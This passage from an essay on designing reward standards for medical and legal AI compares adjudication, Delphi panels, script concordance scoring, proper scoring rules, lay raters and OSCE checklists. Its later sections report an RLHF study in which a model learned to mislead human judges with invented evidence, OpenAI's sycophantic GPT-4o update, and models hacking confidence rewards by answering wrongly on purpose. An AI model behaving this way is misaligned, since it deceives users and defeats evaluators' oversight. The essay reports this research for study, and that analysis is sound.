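The specialists' majority vote missed 25 cases, or 11.9%. In 22 of them, the majority had seen no disease at all. Krause and colleagues also examined why the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. The most common reason, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artefacts such as dust on the lens. If one grader spots a microaneurysm that two others overlooked, the two will outvote the one, but a discussion gives them a reason to look again.

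Three specialists with these detection rates and independent mistakes would find about 87% of cases by majority vote. The actual figure was close, at 88.1%, but that doesn't establish that shared training did little harm, because the study could not detect mistakes that all three specialists made. They discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so if all three overlooked the same microaneurysm, the reference standard would record the eye as healthy.

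The discussions also settled questions of definition. Deposits near the centre of vision can be a reason to refer a patient, and the specialists had used different rules for how near. For the test photographs, they agreed on a distance of one width of the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The rule was two widths for a separate set of photographs used to tune the model. Examining a photograph more closely cannot show which rule is right, so adjudication here meant choosing one, and another panel could have chosen differently. All three specialists also said they had graded more precisely than in everyday practice. A model graded against their answers may therefore be held to a higher standard than doctors normally meet with patients.

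The effect of adjudicated grades on the trained model is harder to isolate. About 1.67 million training photographs kept their ordinary grades, and the researchers used 3,737 adjudicated photographs only to choose settings such as image resolution. They measured the chance that the model would score a random photograph showing moderate or worse disease above a random one without it. Judged against the consensus, this rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. But the new model also had sharper images, more training data and a newer design. Krause and colleagues leave training on adjudicated grades to future work.

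A comparison of image resolutions gives better evidence of adjudication's value. When the task was to detect even mild disease, sharper images improved the model's score by only about 1% measured against the majority vote, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus. Graders most often missed microaneurysms, which could be a single pixel in the blurrier images. A developer who relied on the majority vote might have decided that sharper images were hardly worth the trouble. Someone training a legal or medical model could follow the same plan, using cheaper grades for training and a few hundred adjudicated answers to choose between rubrics or model judges.

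### The Delphi method

In a face-to-face discussion, a senior or forceful expert can sway the others. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the experts anonymous to each other. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. This repeats until they reach a level of agreement fixed in advance or complete a set number of rounds.

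Suppose twelve housing lawyers have to set the penalty in the earlier tenant's rubric for citing a law that doesn't apply. In the first round their proposals run from 3 to 15 points. The coordinator reports the median, 8, along with anonymous arguments, for example that a tenant who relies on the wrong law may lose in court. In the second round the proposals run from 6 to 10. The lawyers have not yet agreed on what the model should learn, because the thorough answer with the wrong citation still wins with a penalty of 6 but loses with a penalty of 10. Many panels would nonetheless call that range consensus.

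Experts may also move towards the median simply because it is the median. As with Angoff panels, it is worth keeping the first-round answers.

*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) used a Delphi process to produce the scoring criteria and adjudication to settle disputed scores. Two general practitioners scored each answer independently. If their scores on any item differed by more than 10 points, a senior colleague decided or the three met to reach agreement. This division is sensible because Delphi rounds are slow, so they suit criteria and weights that will apply to many tasks, while a third doctor can settle a single score in minutes.

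### Credit in proportion to expert support

Votes, adjudication and Delphi all usually end in one answer. The script concordance test, an exam format in medical education, keeps the disagreement in the scoring key. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how it works. Each question gives a short case, an option the doctor is considering and a new finding. The examinee says on a scale from −2 to +2 how the finding changes the option. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions individually, and

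credit for an answer = panel members who chose it ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose a doctor wants a CT scan with contrast dye for an elderly patient who may have a blood clot in the lung, and then learns that the patient has had kidney trouble, which the dye could worsen. Ten experts split 6, 3 and 1:

| Effect of the finding on the scan | Experts | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
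| Contraindicated (−1) | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| No change (0) | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| Indicated (+1) | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |

An examinee who picks either of the other two points on the scale gets no credit. Writers of ordinary multiple-choice exams would probably discard this question because the experts disagree. Fournier and colleagues keep such questions because these questions distinguish experienced from inexperienced examinees better than ones on which the whole panel agrees. Fournier and colleagues do discard questions on which the panel's answers are widely scattered.

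Supporters of the test point out that scores rise with experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 51.6 for medical students, 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists. This is good evidence that the test measures something doctors acquire in practice. But because the answer key comes from experienced doctors, the test could be measuring their habits as well as sound judgment.

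*Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) raises three objections. First, the key contradicts itself. In the example, it gives credit both for saying that the kidney trouble counts against the scan and for saying that it counts in favour. Second, studies of the test's reliability have generally ignored how much scores would change with another panel or on a retest. Third, answers at the ends of the scale earn less on average than those near the middle. In a reanalysis of one exam, an examinee who chose 0 for every question would have outscored most of the people who took it properly. Lineberry and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend this way of scoring.

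Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) replied that scoring the test was "not a black and white issue", and Lineberry and colleagues (2014) answered that strong claims about examinees need stronger evidence. Later results weaken the third objection. The reanalysed exam had a panel of only eight. On three other exams with panels of at least 15, an examinee who chose 0 for every question would have scored 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations below the average, and nobody seems to have tried it. Exam writers can also limit the number of questions for which 0 is the most popular answer.

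Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students write out the reasoning behind their answers. Nearly all the answers that earned credit came with reasons that matched the experts'. This is evidence against lucky guessing as an explanation for the scores, but the scores still measure agreement with one panel.

The second objection is therefore the most serious one left, and it matters more for small panels. If six of ten randomly chosen experts favour an answer, the share of the whole profession that favours it could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Another panel of ten might reverse the credits for the first two answers. Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 panel members for important exams and say that having more than 20 brings little improvement.

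Researchers have adapted script concordance tests for AI. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* presents one such benchmark, on which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o, although o1-preview usually did better on other medical tests. *ER-Reason* (2025) uses the same question format for emergency medicine, but instead of giving proportional credit, it has two physicians answer each question and a third settle their disagreements.

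### Partial credit still trains the majority answer

Proportional credit looks like a way to teach a model that experts disagree. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it doesn't work that way. Suppose a model gives the three answers in the CT example with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. Then

average reward = 1 × *a* + 0.5 × *b* + 0.17 × *c*

A model earns the highest average score, 1, by always giving the majority answer. One that copied the panel, giving the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, would average 0.77. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group, and a group of ten answers split 6, 3 and 1 also averages 0.77. The three answers that earn half marks fall below that average, so training makes them less likely. With enough training, the minority answers disappear, just as they would if only the majority answer earned credit.

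Letting a randomly chosen expert grade each answer doesn't help either. The three answers then score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on average, so the model still scores highest by always giving the first.

Partial credit can teach a model worse answers when it can't tell two kinds of question apart. Suppose the experts split six to four between −1 and 0 on one question, and six to four between +1 and 0 on another that looks the same to the model. If only the majority answer counts, −1 and +1 each earn 0.5 on average and 0 earns nothing. With proportional credit, −1 and +1 still average 0.5, but 0 earns 0.67 on both questions. The model therefore learns to answer that the finding makes no difference, which most of the experts rejected both times. A student would have to think of choosing the midpoint as a strategy, but a model only has to give that answer by chance during training for the reward to reinforce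 it.

### Scoring probabilities

A developer can preserve the disagreement by having the model give a probability for each answer and scoring those probabilities. But if the reward were the probability the model gave to a randomly chosen expert's answer, the model would learn to report certainty even when experts disagree. If experts split 60%, 30% and 10% across three answers, reporting those percentages earns 0.46 on average, while putting 100% on the majority answer earns 0.6.

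A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines it as a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated probability matches the true one. One example is the Brier score. For each possible answer, it squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for the answer the expert gave, 0 for the others), then adds up the results.

If the model states 60%, 30% and 10% and the expert chose the majority answer, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. If the expert chose the second answer it is 0.86, and if the third, 1.26. Weighting these by how often each happens gives an average of 0.54. Other statements do worse:

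| Stated probabilities | Average penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.54 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.61 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.80 |

The average penalty is 0.54 plus the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the panel's shares, so both overconfidence and excessive caution increase the penalty.

A related method works on the probabilities with which the model actually chooses among fixed options. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts the model's probability of choosing an answer from the usual reward of 1 or 0. Suppose experts split 60%, 30% and 10% over three answers, and a random expert does the grading. If the model gives the majority answer 80% of the time and the second answer 15% of the time, their average rewards are 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, so training shifts the model back towards the second. Once the model's probabilities match the experts'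 split, every answer has an average reward of zero and the shifting stops. On average, this training follows the Brier score.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a developer who already knows the right label can apply the scoring rule directly, with less random variation. A developer who has kept all ten experts' votes can train directly on the share of votes each label received and doesn't need reinforcement learning for this step. *SanSi* compared the two approaches in three pairs of runs. Average accuracy was about the same, at 71.7% and 72.0%. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was smaller with reinforcement learning in all three pairs, but three pairs are too few to settle which approach is better.

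Neither approach works directly for a legal memo, because nobody can list all the memos a lawyer might write. The model can instead write one answer and state its confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward by Damani and colleagues that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If a randomly chosen expert decides what is correct, the model does best by giving the majority answer with 60% confidence, which earns 0.36 on average. The second most popular answer earns at most 0.09. The user learns that experts disagree, but not that three of the four who reject the majority answer favour the same alternative.

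The choice of proper scoring rule also matters. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty, the majority answer with 60% confidence earns −0.07 on average, while an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model would therefore do better by being wrong on purpose, which is why the guide recommends the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that reward hacking of stated confidence also occurs on practical datasets, so developers can't assume that a reasonable-looking formula is safe.

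Even a good scoring rule only teaches the model what the panel thinks. If all ten experts learned the same outdated rule, the model will assign almost all its probability to the wrong answer.

### Changing the task

A developer can also change the question or leave it out. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI advises customers to check that experts working independently agree when they see only the instructions and information the model will see. A physician who remembers the real patient behind a case may not notice that the written version is unclear.

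When experts disagree, the first thing to try is adding missing context. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when a prompt was unclear or left out information they needed. In the CT example, a recent kidney test might bring all ten experts to the same answer. If real users will leave that information out, the developer can reward the model for asking for it. Lyu and colleagues write separate criteria for questions that a follow-up could clear up and questions that need an in-person examination. When an examination is needed, the answer should include what the model can't establish and a low-risk way to find out.

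Dropping disputed tasks makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it can discard many tasks. If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority answer is right 89.6% of the time. Keeping only the questions on which all three agree raises that to 98.5% but discards 48% of the questions. Lyu and colleagues would have lost about 3,150 of their 7,034 questions. The lost questions would also tend to be those on which professionals most need a second opinion.

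The last option is to accept several answers. If the first two answers in the CT example each earn 1 and the third earns 0, training discourages the third without favouring either of the others. The model won't learn the 60–30 split between them. Someone also has to decide how much support makes an answer acceptable. Three experts in ten may seem enough, but one in ten is harder to judge, because that expert could be unreliable or could be the only one who has read the latest trial.

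For written advice, a rubric can instead reward an answer that explains both positions and what the choice between them depends on. Experts who disagree about whether to order the scan may still agree that the patient's doctor should hear the arguments for both.

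## What can lay people judge, and where do they go wrong?

Patients and clients read many of a model's answers without a doctor or lawyer present. Most can't tell whether an answer is technically correct. They are better placed to judge whether they understood it, whether it addressed their problem, and which risks they would accept.

Suppose a model advises a tenant to contest an eviction notice in court. She can't tell whether the defence it describes exists where she lives. But she may already have found another flat and mainly want her deposit back, which a housing lawyer grading the answer wouldn't know. It is also up to her whether a 40% chance of winning is worth the legal costs, though she needs a lawyer to estimate that chance.

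A tenant may misread the deadline in a letter and still call the letter clear, so her sense of having understood it is less reliable than it seems. A developer could ask her what she would do next and by when, then check her reply against the letter. Doctors do something similar when they ask patients to repeat instructions back to them.

### Patients who mark doctors

Medical schools have used lay raters for decades. In a practical exam called an OSCE, candidates move through short stations, at many of which they treat a standardized patient, someone trained to act out the same illness for every candidate. Some schools also ask these patients to mark the candidates, so their marks can be compared with physicians' marks.

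The closest agreement comes from *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* (Yousuf and Yousuf, 2019), in which 32 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology in Karachi broke bad news, obtained consent and calmed an angry patient. At each of six stations, the simulated patient, a specialist and a clinical teacher from another field marked the same conversation on the same form. The patients' marks correlated with the specialists' at 0.84, the same as the other teachers' marks. Medical training in another field gave no advantage over three hours' training in how to use the form when ranking trainees on communication.

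The patients were much more generous, however, giving an average mark of 65.2 compared with the specialists' 49.2. With a pass mark of 60, the average trainee would pass on the patients' marks but fail on the specialists'. In training with GRPO, this leniency would cancel out if one lay assessor graded the whole group, but a developer who set a pass mark on lay ratings would have to correct for it.

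Agreement was weaker in two studies that included more medical content:

| Study | What the raters judged | Correlation with physicians | Patients' average mark | Physicians' average mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yousuf and Yousuf | Communication | 0.84 | 65.2 | 49.2 |
| Mahmoud | Whole consultation, including knowledge | 0.53 | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| McLaughlin and colleagues | Physical examination | 0.4 | 90.4% | 82.2% |

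In *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?*, McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues (2006) also compared 52 Canadian students' marks with their results in a later written exam. On average, students scored 0.88 points higher on the written exam for each extra point physicians had given them. Patients' marks had no significant relationship with the written exam results. The researchers suspect that patients can't tell whether a student understands a physical examination or has only learned the movements.

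That explanation is plausible, but the comparison favoured the physicians. They marked six stations, including heart and lung examinations, while patients marked two others, the knee and the spleen. An average over two stations is less reliable than one over six, which lowers its correlation with any other measure. The written exam also tested medical knowledge, which physicians are trained to notice. In the table, agreement falls as the technical content rises, but the three studies also differed in country, training and design.

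Standardized patients can be wrong about simple facts too. Wollney, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?*, compared patients' marks for 93 new doctors in Florida with those of observers trained in health communication. Patients gave significantly higher marks on 21 of 30 items. They credited 67% of the doctors with telling the patient to keep using a nicotine patch, while the observers credited 16%. Recognizing that a doctor mentioned a nicotine patch takes no medical training, so memory is a more likely cause of the difference than lack of expertise. The patients had a few minutes to fill in the form after each encounter, while the observers worked from video.

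Memory matters less for written answers, which an assessor can reread. But replaying a video wouldn't settle the disagreement about courtesy, for which the patients' average was 0.95 out of 1 and the observers' was 0.72. The patient's mark seems the better evidence of how the conversation felt to the person in the room, although an actor who plays the same scene nine times a day may feel it less than a real patient would.

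People who play patients in clinical exams can also notice when students are performing for the examiner. Mahmoud (2024), in *Investigating the Use of Simulated Patient Ratings in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations*, interviewed the six people who had played patients for 72 final-year students in Riyadh. They complained that students asked about their concerns and then didn't wait for the reply. One called it "a charade for the examiner". This behaviour is much like reward hacking, and a checklist that gives a point for asking about concerns would credit it.

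The same interviews show how a lay rater can be misled. One patient found knowledge hard to assess and feared being "conned by a confident student". Another seemed content to rely on confidence: "If they're convinced, I will be convinced." A third objected to a student's scrubs and trainers. All six interviewees worked at the hospital and three were senior nurses, so people with no medical background might find it even harder to tell confidence from knowledge.

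### Members of the public on a standard-setting panel

Lay people can also help set pass marks. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US pupils and reports how many reach levels called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Its governing board chooses the scores for these levels after hearing from panels. Under the board's long-standing formula, each panel is about 55% teachers, 15% other educators and 30% members of the public. The public members come from outside education but should know something about the subject, as an engineer on a mathematics panel would.

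A 30% share gives lay members limited influence if the panel averages its ratings. If they all wanted a mark 10 points lower than everyone else did, the average would be 3 points lower. They could have more influence by persuading teachers during the discussion, but that depends on how freely they speak and how seriously the teachers take them.

The board has argued with outside evaluators about these levels since the early 1990s. In 1991 it ended its contract with three evaluators, including Michael Scriven, who had earlier defended pass marks against Gene Glass, after they criticized the first attempt to set the levels. The National Academy of Education and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published critical reports in 1993. Later in the decade, a National Research Council committee called the process "fundamentally flawed". The board's defenders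 replied that the panels had followed accepted methods and that the critics had overlooked favourable evidence. In 2017 a National Academies committee largely accepted that the original procedures had met the professional standards of their time, but wanted more evidence about what the levels mean. By law, the levels remain in use on a trial basis until the Commissioner for Education Statistics determines, after an evaluation, that they are reasonable, valid and informative to the public.

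Much of the criticism concerned the Angoff-style task of estimating how borderline pupils would do on each question. Panels arrived at quite different marks for multiple-choice questions and for questions that required long written answers. Teachers did the same task, so this is weak evidence against including the public. It does suggest that lay members contribute less when they have to make estimates that experts also find difficult. A client on a panel for legal answers could contribute more by saying which of two letters she could act on.

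### Confidence in advice that nobody checked

Being willing to act on advice is different from judging it well. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked people in the UK to read answers to 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property. The questions were based on real ones from an online forum. Half of the answers each person saw came from ChatGPT and half from specialist lawyers. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

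Among 50 participants who did not know who had written the answers, ChatGPT's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' averaged 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 for ChatGPT and 6.82 for the lawyers. Another 50 participants knew the source, and the averages of 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers did not differ significantly. The preference for ChatGPT's answers is consistent but small, and people felt fairly confident about acting on advice from either source.

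The study did not check whether the advice was accurate, so it can't show that people preferred worse advice. But some of the published examples show what a lay reader would miss. In one, a man's father has a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the citation and explained the offence as obstruction. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of local traffic orders. In another, the council had rejected a metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying, while the lawyer wrote that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets height rules, with exceptions for places such as conservation areas. The two answers would lead the reader to do different things, and a reader who can't interpret the legislation can judge them by little except how convincing they sound.

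ChatGPT's answers were harder to read than the lawyers', so simpler writing probably doesn't explain the preference. They were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 170, but scored 72 on a readability index where 50 is difficult and 60 is very difficult. The lawyers' answers scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complexity as a sign of quality. If so, confidence ratings are a poor substitute for checking whether people understood the answers.

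The lawyers were also working in an unfamiliar format, since they rarely give a client a single paragraph of advice. They tend to hedge because they can lose their licence or face a negligence claim. A hedge can sound weak to someone who wants an answer, even if it is the most accurate part of the advice.

The evidence from medicine includes a measure of accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions from a telemedicine site, along with doctors' replies, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, classing 56% as high and 44% as low. In one of three experiments with lay participants, 96 people each read ten randomly chosen questions with a single answer, without knowing its source:

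| Answer | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Judged valid | Ease of understanding, from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.97 |

People judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, which is worrying if they would act on them. But trust in those answers and willingness to follow them did not differ statistically significantly from the results for the doctors' answers. The doctors' replies were also hard to read. One about taping an athlete's fingers contains several spelling mistakes and is barely coherent. Readers who marked it down for clarity were qualified to do so.

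The "low accuracy" group also included answers that no physician had rated inaccurate. Each physician rated an answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and three ratings of "maybe accurate" with one of "accurate" were enough to put it in the low group. The physicians apparently knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. In a later comparison, six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Three of the original four, who did know, rated GPT-3's much lower. Some of the apparent overtrust among lay people may therefore reflect the physicians' distrust of the model.

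GPT-3 is long outdated, and current models presumably give fewer bad medical answers, but that doesn't make patients any better at recognizing one.

### When approval becomes the reward

People's difficulty in spotting errors matters more once a model is trained on their approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

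In the reading task, a small model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was correct. They earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues compared the freelancers' verdicts on answers from before and after training with two reward models, one that had learned from ratings of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences.

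Training the model made people approve more of its answers but barely made those answers more accurate. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. With the task-specific reward model, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained model had learned to pick out favourable evidence, sometimes to invent it, and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

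The finding extends beyond lay people. Most readers would need around fifteen minutes to read the passages, so three minutes left no time to check an argument properly. In a second task, ten engineering and computer science students judged programs and could run their own tests. After the model was trained on a reward that imitated quick tests like theirs, their approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The same could happen to hurried experts, such as the physicians who spent only minutes on each of Ant Group's rubrics.

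This was a 2024 experiment on small models, but a year later a similar problem reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, and admitted that its changes had weakened the influence of the main one (quoted at length in Willison, 2025). It withdrew the update within days.

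In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and thought the combination was to blame. OpenAI also considers a thumbs-down useful, since it usually means something went wrong.

What lay people can judge depends partly on when they are asked. A tenant who has just read a letter can say whether it reassured her. Three months later, she can say whether the court accepted her defence and whether she kept her deposit. Her later judgment is much better evidence that the letter met her need, though she still can't know whether different advice would have worked better. Few developers can wait three months for a training reward.

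### What experts assume about clients

Experts can go wrong too, because they often have to guess what a client would ask and want to know. In PRBench, Scale AI's benchmark for law and finance, 47% of the 500 legal tasks and 26% of the 600 finance tasks are labeled "non-expert", meaning they are the kind of question a client might ask. But Akyürek and colleagues had professionals write the users' side of every conversation as well as every rubric, so the "non-expert" legal questions are lawyers' versions of what a client would say.

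These versions may be tidier than the originals. The professionals' instructions encouraged them to hint at the relevant jurisdiction where it mattered, which makes grading less subjective. Real clients often leave it out or, like the man asking about his father's ticket, name a law that may not exist. Someone writing a rubric for the tidy question has no reason to reward a model for noticing that mistake. The rubric also can't reflect anything a client wants but has never told a lawyer, such as advice that won't provoke a landlord who lives upstairs.

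UK law has dealt with a more serious form of this problem. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. When a woman with diabetes gives birth vaginally, the baby's shoulders have a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk. Serious harm to the baby was rare, and the obstetrician believed that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

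The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim. They applied a test under which doctors were generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what they had chosen to disclose, and other specialists supported the obstetrician. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced that test. A doctor must now take reasonable care to tell a patient about a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. There are narrow exceptions, such as when telling the patient would seriously harm her health. The judges added that a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk matters, because that also depends on the patient's circumstances and on what an injury would mean for her life.

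If the older test were applied to a rubric, a panel of obstetricians could decide that an answer about birth options need not mention the risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. Under the new test, their agreement would not be enough, because the standard is what the pregnant woman would want to know. Obstetricians would still have to supply the risk figure of 9% to 10%. Patients don't have full control of the decision either, because a court decides what a reasonable patient would consider significant.

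The ruling does not reward listing every risk either. The judges said that doctors must make the information comprehensible and do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical detail. Rubrics that mostly give points for including information push a model towards overloading patients in this way. A criterion closer to the ruling would be whether a patient could explain the main risks of each option after reading the answer.

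In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that professional opinion still determines which treatments count as reasonable options. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor, supported by responsible medical opinion, considers only four reasonable, the doctor need not discuss the other six. The patient then chooses among the four. This protects patients from unsuitable treatments, but a patient might never hear about an option she would have chosen.

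### Criteria from patients and clients

Experts or models wrote the criteria in the medical, legal and financial rubrics discussed so far. The five-role method of Fu and colleagues includes a "user", but a language model plays that role. Its instructions emphasize whether an answer is useful and fits the user's intent, and leave safety and clear communication to the "educator". The user role therefore doesn't specifically cover which risks a user would accept or whether the user understood the answer, two of the things a real user knows best.

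Interviews like Mahmoud's could supply better material. The people who played patients gave higher marks to a student who checked back on their replies, and they wanted a plan that made sense to them. Criteria for written answers could reflect these preferences, such as "restates the person's main concern correctly" or "offers a next step the person can take without specialist help". But six hospital employees are too few to represent patients, and the objection to trainers shows that some preferences shouldn't become criteria. A developer would need to ask people who have the problem, because the participants in the legal and medical studies were only imagining that they did.

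Patients could also help decide which risks an answer has to mention. A developer could give 100 pregnant women with diabetes the obstetricians' figures and ask which risks they would want to hear about before choosing how to give birth. If 90 named the baby's shoulders getting stuck, a criterion requiring answers to mention that risk would be easy to justify. If 15 named some rarer complication, someone would have to decide whether 15 is enough, because the Montgomery test sets no threshold.

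Lay ratings are safest when someone else has checked the facts. McLaughlin and colleagues cite a proposal for medical exams in which patients judge communication and physicians judge problem solving. How a developer combines the two kinds of judgment matters a great deal. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 from a lawyer and a wrong one earns 0, while clients rate how well each answer meets their needs:

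| Answer | Lawyer | Clients | 20% lawyer, 80% clients | Clients' rating, if the lawyer approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: correct but hard to follow | 1 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| B: correct and clear | 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| C: wrong but persuasive | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, the average reward is 0.69, so GRPO makes the wrong answer C more likely and the correct answer A less likely. If clients' ratings count only for answers the lawyer has approved, the average is 0.4, and GRPO makes B more likely, C less likely and leaves A alone. The clients' ratings still decide between A and B, which the lawyer scored equally. But C earns the highest reward of the three if the lawyer overlooks its error.

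## Do checklists or overall judgments make the better standard?

The lawyer who marks each answer correct or wrong judges it as a whole, while a grader using a rubric makes many smaller judgments and adds them up. Medical schools have compared these two ways of marking since the 1990s. At each station of an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), the examiner can tick off a checklist of actions, give one overall rating, or do both.

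### What clinical exams found

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, in their first to sixth year of training, on eight simulated procedures. For each procedure, one surgeon completed a checklist specific to it and then gave an overall rating, while a second surgeon gave only an overall rating.

The overall ratings did better. On a measure of how consistently the eight stations ranked the residents, where 1 is perfect, the checklists scored 0.79, ratings after a checklist 0.89 and ratings alone 0.85. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the ratings raised this to 71%. Surgeons might have rated senior residents higher because they knew who was senior, but this is less likely because the ratings also predicted independent evaluations of the finished operations better than the checklists did. In *The risks of thoroughness*,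 Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) had already found that a single overall rating per station was as reliable as a detailed checklist for 96 medical students.

The best-known result is that experienced doctors scored worse on checklists than trainees did (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*). A checklist typically gives a point for each question asked, so a student who has no idea what is wrong collects points by asking about everything. An experienced doctor may recognize the problem early and miss points by skipping questions that no longer matter.

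Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for this difference in recordings of 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians, who each interviewed two standardized patients. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said. The rest of what the physicians said included summaries, information and empathy, which earn no points on a checklist that counts questions. However, only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests.

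Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that the case against checklists rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not, while both rose equally at 13 stations. This is good evidence that checklists can track progress during training. But nobody studied was past residency, so the study can't show whether a doctor with twenty years' experience would lose points by skipping questions.

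Checklists work well for some skills, such as heart ultrasound. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, the median checklist score was 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. Raters also agreed much more closely on checklist totals (ICC 0.95) than on overall ratings (0.61). Checklists probably suit heart scans because a scan requires a standard set of views, so a consultant who omits one has missed something, whereas a doctor who leaves out a question in an interview may not need the answer.

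Professional work outside medicine includes both kinds of task. Checking whether a court filing has every required signature is like the heart scan, so a checklist suits it. Advising a client whether to sue is more like the interview, because a good lawyer may base the advice on one decisive point and leave out ten others.

### Setting a checklist's pass mark from overall ratings

Exam boards can also combine the two. In borderline regression, the examiner fills in the checklist and separately rates the whole performance, for example as "clearly a family physician", "borderline" or "clearly not a family physician". The board then fits a straight line through all the candidates' results to find the checklist score that corresponds to a borderline rating, and uses that score as the pass mark.

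Take five invented candidates at one station:

| Examiner's overall rating | Checklist score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (clear fail) | 40 |
| 2 (borderline) | 55 |
| 3 (pass) | 61 |
| 4 (good) | 73 |
| 5 (excellent) | 81 |

The line that fits these results best is

checklist score = 32 + 10 × rating

A borderline rating of 2 gives a pass mark of 52. The examiners only have to recognize a borderline performance when they see one, whereas Angoff judges have to imagine a candidate and name a score. *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE* reports a real station where a borderline rating corresponded to a checklist score of 72.

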